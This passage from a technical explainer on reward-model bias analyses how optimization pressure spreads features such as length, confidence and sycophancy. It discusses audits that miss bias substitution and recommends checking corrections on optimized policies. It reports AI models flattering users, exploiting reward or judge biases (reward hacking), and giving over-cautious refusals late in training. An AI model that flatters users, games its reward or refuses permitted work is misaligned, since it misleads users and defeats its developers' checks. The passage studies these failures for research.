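Best-of-N sampling has its own version of the theorem, which uses ranks in place of scores. Let U(y) be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than y. A sampled response wins if the other N − 1 samples all score no higher, which happens with probability U^(N−1). Any of the N samples could be the winner, so selection multiplies the probability of y by N·U^(N−1). If there are no ties, it follows that

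drift = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Doubling every score has no effect on best-of-N sampling, because the ranking stays the same. In reinforcement learning, it would have the same effect as doubling β. The multiplier N·U^(N−1) can't exceed N, so best-of-16 can raise a feature from 0.1% of responses to at most 1.6%.

With N = 2 the result is especially simple. Selection can change the feature's share only when exactly one of the two samples has it, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If the sample with the feature wins a share w of these contests, then

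drift = 2p(1 − p)(w − ½).

So the win rate among the policy's own responses predicts drift under best-of-2, while the difference in average scores predicts drift under weak reinforcement learning.

### A test with agreeing and correcting responses

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of the score difference predicts the direction of drift. They took their prompts from a collection of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous answer. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and guesses that it can.

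For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses supporting the user's view had the higher average score. This fraction was similar for the three reward models, and slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

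The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of this difference and ran best-of-N sampling with a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on prompts where correction had scored higher. The difference measured on one model's responses thus predicted which way another model would drift, although the theory guarantees this only for responses from the policy itself.

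The two instructions may also have produced responses in different styles, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. If the agreeing responses were more encouraging, the reward models may have rewarded the encouragement more than the agreement. That would be a serious flaw in a measurement of the edit effect, but it matters less for predicting drift, provided the policy is also more encouraging when it agrees with users without being instructed to.

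The test gives little information about the size of the drift, because the size depends on how often the policy initially agrees, and the test uses a fixed split of 64 to 64.

They also compared the starting model with a published version of it trained with PPO, and found the PPO version more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This doesn't follow directly from the first result, since correction scored higher on most prompts. Larger shifts on the remaining prompts could explain it, as could a difference between the reward used in PPO and the three reward models tested.

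### When stronger pressure reverses the direction

As β grows, e^(βr) gives more and more weight to the highest scores, so averages become a worse guide. Shapira and colleagues show this with a simple construction. Suppose every response with a feature scores 1. Of the responses without it, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5. The feature has the higher average, by 0.95 points. If half of the starting policy's responses have it, its share changes as follows:

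| Optimization pressure (β) | Share of responses with the feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 3% |

Weak pressure favours the feature because responses with it usually score higher, but strong pressure favours the rare responses that score 5, none of which has the feature. An investigator could easily miss these rare responses because a sample of 64 responses without the feature has a 53% chance of containing none of them.

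A reversal can also happen with less extreme scores. Suppose the reward model now deducts half a point for the step-by-step layout. Answers with the layout still average 0.3 points, compared with 0.2 for the others, because they are more often correct. With β = 1, the layout's share rises slightly, from 50% to 52%. With β = 5, it falls to 24%, because nearly all the answers are then correct and the layout's share depends mainly on the deduction. The sign of the edit effect therefore matches the direction of the change under strong pressure but not under weak pressure.

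Very low scores have the opposite effect, which fades quickly as reinforcement learning gets stronger. Suppose all correcting responses score 0, while 60% of agreeing responses score 1 and 40% score −2. Agreement wins most comparisons, so best-of-2 makes it more common. But its average score is 0.2 points lower, so very weak reinforcement learning makes it less common. Above a β of about 0.2, reinforcement learning also makes agreement more common, because the responses that score 1 gain more weight than those that score −2 lose.

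### Length as an early example

Before this theory existed, researchers had noticed that policies wrote longer responses after reinforcement learning. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came with the extra length. They trained policies with seven billion parameters on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations with an assistant).

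On WebGPT, PPO increased the average response from 100 to 230 tokens and the reward by 0.82 points. When responses from before and after training were compared within 20-token bands of length, the reward rose by only 0.02 points, or 2% of the total gain. This share was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack, where responses were already close to the length limit. The rest of the gain isn't necessarily a bonus for length itself, because longer answers may also have contained more information.

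They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, a simulated panel of AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. Results were similarly close on the other two datasets. The judges may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those responses were longer than the ones from the policy trained on length.

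The study also allows a rough check of the covariance theorem. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward among eight responses to the same prompt and repeated this for several reward models trained on altered data.

| Dataset | Longer response preferred in the data | Correlation of length with reward | Length before PPO | Length after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 tokens | 230 tokens |
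| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 tokens | 257 tokens |

The preference for longer responses was weakest in the WebGPT data, but that dataset produced the strongest correlation and the largest increase in length. At least in these three cases, the scores on generated responses predicted the increase in length better than the preference data did.

The study reports both a correlation and a final length for 11 combinations of reward model and dataset, including the altered reward models. In ten of them, the correlation was positive and responses became longer. In the other, a Stack reward model trained on data balanced by length, the correlation was −0.09 and responses shrank from 203 to 148 tokens. The sign of the correlation matched the direction of the length change every time, but its size was a less reliable guide to the amount. One altered reward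 model for RLCD lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, yet the policy trained with it wrote 112 tokens on average instead of 94. The theorem uses covariance, which also depends on how widely lengths and scores vary, so correlation alone can't predict the amount of drift.

Attempts to suppress length during PPO had mixed results, and penalising it often stopped the reward from improving at all.

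### Habits traced in released models

Companies rarely publish the reward signals behind their products, but OpenAI has described two cases in which it traced a released model's habit to its training. In the first, an update to GPT-4o made the model markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

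The small-β formula shows how this can happen, because the covariance with a sum of signals is the sum of the covariances. In an invented example, flattering responses average half a point less than others on the main signal and 0.8 points more on user ratings. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.11 points and becomes less common. If the signals stay the same but are weighted equally, flattery raises the combined score by 0.15 points and becomes more common.

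OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no scores to support it. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, most offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after launch.

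The evidence is stronger for the goblins. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which makes the word about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. This pointed to the reward for that personality. The investigators took outputs from the training run itself and compared those with creature words to those without, so their comparison is very close to the quantity that predicts drift.

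The theorem doesn't explain why the habit spread to other personalities. It treats every prompt separately, so it predicts no change where the reward doesn't apply. But in a neural network, the same parameters produce the responses to all prompts. OpenAI also found many creature words in GPT-5.5's supervised training data, and describes a loop in which a model's outputs become training examples for later models. Each pass through such a loop raises the feature's starting share, so the next round of optimization has more to select from.

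OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal responsible, and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

Developers can look for such habits earlier by counting features throughout training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of conversational models in production, uses short functions to detect emojis, stock phrases and other stylistic features. The team checks whether these features correlate with preference labels or reward, and tracks how often they appear in the model's outputs after each stage of training. This method requires no edited pairs, but it covers only features that someone has thought to count.

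Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, looked for changes inside the model instead. They kept a language model fixed and trained a small add-on to strengthen or weaken its internal features, which a sparse autoencoder had identified. Training on preference data raised the share of active features related to style, such as formatting and punctuation, by 155% in a model with two billion parameters and by 256% in one with nine billion. The share related to concepts like honesty and safety fell by 44% and 54%. Switching off the add-on's changes to style features also hurt its performance on the preference data more than switching off its changes to concept features. However, the add-on may not learn what ordinary training would. The larger model's score on a mathematics test fell from 76% to zero with the add-on, but was 78% after ordinary training on the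 same objective.

Counting the wrong feature can hide the problem. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a policy trained directly on the scores of a learned critic, a model that estimates how good a response is, began to repeat its own answer. The average number of repetitions per response rose from 1.8 to 67.9 as accuracy on new problems fell. The correlation with accuracy was −0.87 for repetitions but only −0.51 for length, so length would have been a much weaker clue to the cause. When the score was converted to pass or fail, response length stayed within 13% of its starting value for 310 training steps, because a response gained nothing from scoring above the pass mark. However, the policy's peak accuracy was lower than it had been with the raw scores.

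## What tests on a fixed set of responses cannot show

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long responses will usually correct it, then test the corrected model on the same kind of data that revealed the problem. That data is the audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and responses. The policy distribution is the set of responses a policy produces after optimization, so it isn't available to test beforehand. A correction can therefore do harm in training even when the audit finds no problem with it.

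Lamparth, Fein and colleagues describe this gap in *Reward Bias Substitution*. One of their examples comes from Park and colleagues (2024), who studied the scores that a policy trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) implicitly gives to responses. These scores correlated only weakly with length on the preference data, but substantially on the trained policy's own responses. Even when training included a length penalty, length explained 19% to 37% of the variance in these scores in 11 of 12 settings.

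### Why the corrected feature always passes

Suppose a regression on the audit set gives length a reliance coefficient g of 0.5 points per hundred words. The developer subtracts that amount from every score:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − g · length(y).

Repeating the regression on the same responses now gives length a coefficient of exactly zero and leaves all the other coefficients unchanged. Arithmetic guarantees this for any reward model, so the zero is no evidence that a policy trained on R′ will be better.

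Optimization depends on something else. By the covariance theorem, weak optimization pressure raises the average of any feature by about β times its covariance with the score. Subtracting g · length from the score therefore changes how confident the optimized policy sounds by about

−β · g · Cov(confidence, length),

where the covariance is taken over the starting policy's responses. Hedges take up words, so confident answers may tend to be shorter. In that case the covariance is negative and the correction makes the policy sound more confident, although the developer only wanted to change its length. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

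Length may be linked to flattery in the same way. One analysis covered 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. A penalty on length could therefore favour endorsement. However, the link depends on how endorsement is measured. When the models gave a separate one-word verdict on the poster, that verdict was not reliably associated with the length of the full response.

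### Five possible outcomes

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies trained from the same language model, one optimized against the original reward model and the other against the corrected reward model. They ask whether the second policy's responses are truly better, and whether any unwanted feature other than the one targeted by the correction has changed.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
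|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much or because the feature carried real information about quality, as length often does. "No effect" means no effect on quality or the other unwanted features, so the policy may still have changed in some other respect.

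Under this definition, a side effect is any change in another unwanted feature, including a decrease. If correcting for length also reduced flattery, that would count, though the developer would probably be pleased.

### Why no audit score can tell the outcomes apart

The central theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* is that the same audit results are possible whether a correction succeeds, succeeds with a side effect, substitutes one bias for another, or overcorrects. This holds for any score computed from the audit responses, their features, their original and corrected rewards, and even their true quality.

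The proof uses three features, here called length, confidence and accuracy, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. True quality is accuracy alone, but the reward model's score is length + confidence + accuracy. The three features are uncorrelated on the audit set, so the regression gives each a coefficient of 1, and the correction leaves confidence + accuracy.

The audit looks encouraging. The correlation between the score and true quality rises from 0.58 to 0.71. But the effect on a policy depends on how length goes together with the other two features in the *starting policy's* responses, and the audit set contains no information about that. With normally distributed features, the covariance formula is exact at any optimization pressure. For β = 1 it gives:

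| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The original proof uses correlations of +0.5 between length and confidence for B and C, which makes confidence fall. The version here reverses the sign, which gives the more worrying case, and the proof still holds.

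All four rows share the same audit set, reward model, correction and true quality, so any audit score must be the same for all four, whether it measures ranking accuracy, length bias or agreement with perfect human judges. Knowing the true quality of every audit response doesn't help distinguish the rows, because the missing information is which responses the starting policy tends to write. Adding features or harder examples to the audit doesn't help either, as long as the responses come from a source other than that policy.

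In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) had already studied a related problem for uncorrected reward models. They asked when the training data guarantee that optimizing the learned reward gives a good policy, and showed that a low average error on those data is generally not enough to guarantee this.

Audits that use only rankings also can't detect changes in the scale of the scores. In the example, the correction reduces the standard deviation of the audit scores from 1.73 to 1.41. In reinforcement learning, this reduction acts like a lower β, so a policy might change less after a correction simply because the push toward high scores is weaker.

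### What would be enough

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that someone who can examine the responses of both optimized policies can always identify the outcome if they can measure the responses' true quality and every unwanted feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which use exactly these measurements. The result's practical value is that it specifies what a developer has to measure.

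Two of the requirements are hard to meet. Developers can rarely measure true quality, so they have to use a substitute such as accuracy on factual questions. They also need a standard of the kind discussed earlier to decide which features are unwanted. The result does not depend on how the developer made the correction, so it also applies to methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model.

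### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in actual training by optimizing Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-V2-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every hundred tokens. At each setting, they trained four policies for 600 steps each.

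They then asked each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and told it to state the probability that each answer was right. They also tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
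| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The larger penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policies also became more confident and less accurate. Their stated confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without a penalty caused none of these problems. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked.

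One way a policy can reduce the length penalty is to remove hedges. At 8 points per hundred tokens, deleting a ten-token hedge reduces the penalty by 0.8 points. Many reward models also score confident answers above hedged ones, which would add to the incentive. But the researchers did not test whether the reward model favoured confidence in the responses these policies wrote, and stating a probability for a trivia answer is different from sounding confident in a conversation.

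The experiment is better evidence of harm than of substitution. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with 0.15 of the increase due to lower accuracy and 0.04 to higher confidence. If the small rise in confidence is not real, the outcome is overcorrection rather than substitution. The size of the harm is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the larger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The researchers didn't count refusals, which could have contributed to the drop in accuracy.

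The larger penalty also did much more than remove a preference for length. Training without a penalty had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, from 192 to 204. The smaller penalty brought them back to 188, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. Clear damage appeared only with the larger penalty, which made responses much shorter than the starting model's, so a more carefully chosen penalty might have done little harm.

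Sycophancy showed no consistent change, even though endorsement was linked to short responses. It was measured by how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. The paper cites Miao and colleagues (2025), who used a similar length penalty with other models and found over-cautious refusals late in training, but did not compare the refusal rate with that of an unpenalised policy. Other features besides confidence are therefore worth monitoring.

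### Two published corrections under best-of-64 sampling

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two existing corrections for length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it, which leaves the reward model unchanged. The other correction, from Fein and colleagues, removes a direction representing length from the reward model's internal activity. It needs no retraining and no assumption about how the score depends on length.

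The researchers applied both corrections to five reward models and used each corrected model to choose the best of 64 responses to every prompt. An AI judge then compared these choices with those of the uncorrected reward model, with an adjustment for length. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table gives the results for AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The correlations are between score and length among responses to the same prompt.

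| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
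| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

By its own standard, calibration worked very well, reducing the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across the pooled responses to all prompts. But best-of-64 sampling only compares responses to the same prompt, and there the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. All three Skywork models switched from scoring longer responses higher to scoring shorter ones higher. On grade-school maths problems, calibration lowered the accuracy of the answers chosen by the Allen Institute's model from 71.5% to 67.9%.

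An audit of the same 64 responses would have revealed the reversed preferences if it had compared responses within each prompt, so the impossibility theorem isn't needed to explain this failure. Regressions should centre their data for the same reason.

Yet a within-prompt audit of length would not have been enough, because the correlation with length was a poor guide here to whether a correction helped. Removing the length direction from the Allen Institute's model brought that correlation almost to zero, as intended, but produced the lowest win rate in the table. Calibration left the smallest Skywork model with the strongest length preference of all, yet its choices improved slightly.

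Most of the differences in win rate are small, and the judge's adjustment for length is imperfect. The comparison between the two methods also needs some caution because three of the researchers had helped develop the method that did better, and they used calibration at a default strength without tuning it for each reward model. Huang and colleagues had reported win rate gains of roughly 7 to 9.5 percentage points when they trained policies on calibrated scores with DPO.

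### Thirty corrections without enough evidence

If the gap between results on fixed responses and results after optimization matters, papers that propose corrections should include measurements on optimized policies. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to show that its method reduced the targeted bias without a side effect.

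In five works, measured quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of them comes from the re-test just described. Another twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out side effects. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's responses. No work measured whether the policy had become more confident.

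Many of these corrections may work well, even though evidence of their success is lacking. The category of five is also broad, and includes the method from Fein and colleagues, which improved the choices of four out of five reward models. Side effects can be minor. The training method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, one of the twelve, improved the policy's win rate, and the refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points under best-of-N sampling. Most developers would probably accept that increase in exchange for the higher win rate.

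### How much the theorem rules out

Later work such as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) cites the paper, but nobody appears to have published a rebuttal of the theorem. There are still good reasons not to overinterpret the theorem.

The theorem proves that audits can mislead, not how often they do. In practice, audits are fairly informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of labelling error and optimized a policy against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of responses chosen by best-of-N sampling, and 0.61 with the quality of policies trained by reinforcement learning, as judged by the other reward models. But those reward models differed in overall quality, and the side effects of a single correction may be harder to predict because the original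 and corrected models can be almost equally accurate.

The proof also assumes that the audit responses don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate how the optimized policy will behave, without training it, by weighting each response in proportion to e^(βr). This is practical when optimization is weak but becomes unreliable as it gets stronger, because the estimate then depends on high-scoring responses that may be too rare to appear in the sample.

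Read strictly, the "pure success" category requires every other unwanted feature to stay exactly the same. Real features are nearly always slightly correlated, so almost every correction has some side effect. The researchers therefore ignore changes too small to distinguish from chance. Under that rule, a larger study of the same correction is more likely to find a side effect because it can detect smaller ones. Setting a threshold in advance for how much change matters would avoid this.

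The most serious limitation is that developers measure only the unwanted features they have listed. They may find that length, confidence and flattery haven't changed in the optimized policies' responses, but a feature nobody thought to measure could still have become more common. An automated search like the one by Wang and colleagues can suggest additions to the list, which developers then have to measure in the policies' responses. Averages can also hide changes. If a policy becomes more confident about medicine and less confident about history, its average confidence may stay the same.

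A good measure of true quality gives some protection here, because it can detect harm from an unlisted feature without identifying the cause. In the length-penalty experiment, TriviaQA scores would have shown the damage even if nobody had measured confidence, but MMLU scores would not have. Relying on a single measure of quality is therefore risky.

### Checking a correction

The most important check is to optimize against both the original and the corrected reward model, starting from the same policy, and compare the results. Best-of-N sampling takes the least compute, but it can't detect a change in the overall scale of the scores. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore also report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, or do a short training run.

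The minimum length of a test run depends on how quickly a policy learns to exploit a bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted four kinds of bias in an AI judge, including preferences for a certain tone and for self-praise, and recorded the training step at which exploitation began. A developer could plant a similar bias to check whether a test run is long enough to reveal it. Rare habits need a longer run because they may become common only after several rounds of training.

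Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with at least two starting policies from different model families, because the four cases in their proof differ only in the starting policy. Two policies can't represent all others, but if the correction helps one and harms the other, the developer knows not to rely on a single result. A developer who already knows which policy they will train with the reward model should include it.

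For each policy, they advise tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with a quality measure that doesn't come from the reward model or a judge using the same criteria. Several training runs per setting are also worthwhile, since four were too few to draw a clear conclusion about the smaller length penalty.

If quality falls, the developer can investigate why by subtracting less of the feature's measured influence, such as a quarter, half or three quarters, and optimizing again. If one of these weaker corrections produces a better policy than the original reward model did, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information, and a different correction is needed.

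The choice of audit set also affects how much the developer subtracts. Suppose the score is a U-shaped function of length. A straight line fitted to the scores of short responses slopes downward, so the correction adds points for length, while a line fitted to those of long responses slopes upward, so the correction subtracts points. In a simulation with such a curve, changing the average length of the audit responses was enough to change the outcome from success with a side effect to substitution. A developer can detect this problem by fitting the correction on two different audit sets and optimizing against each version.
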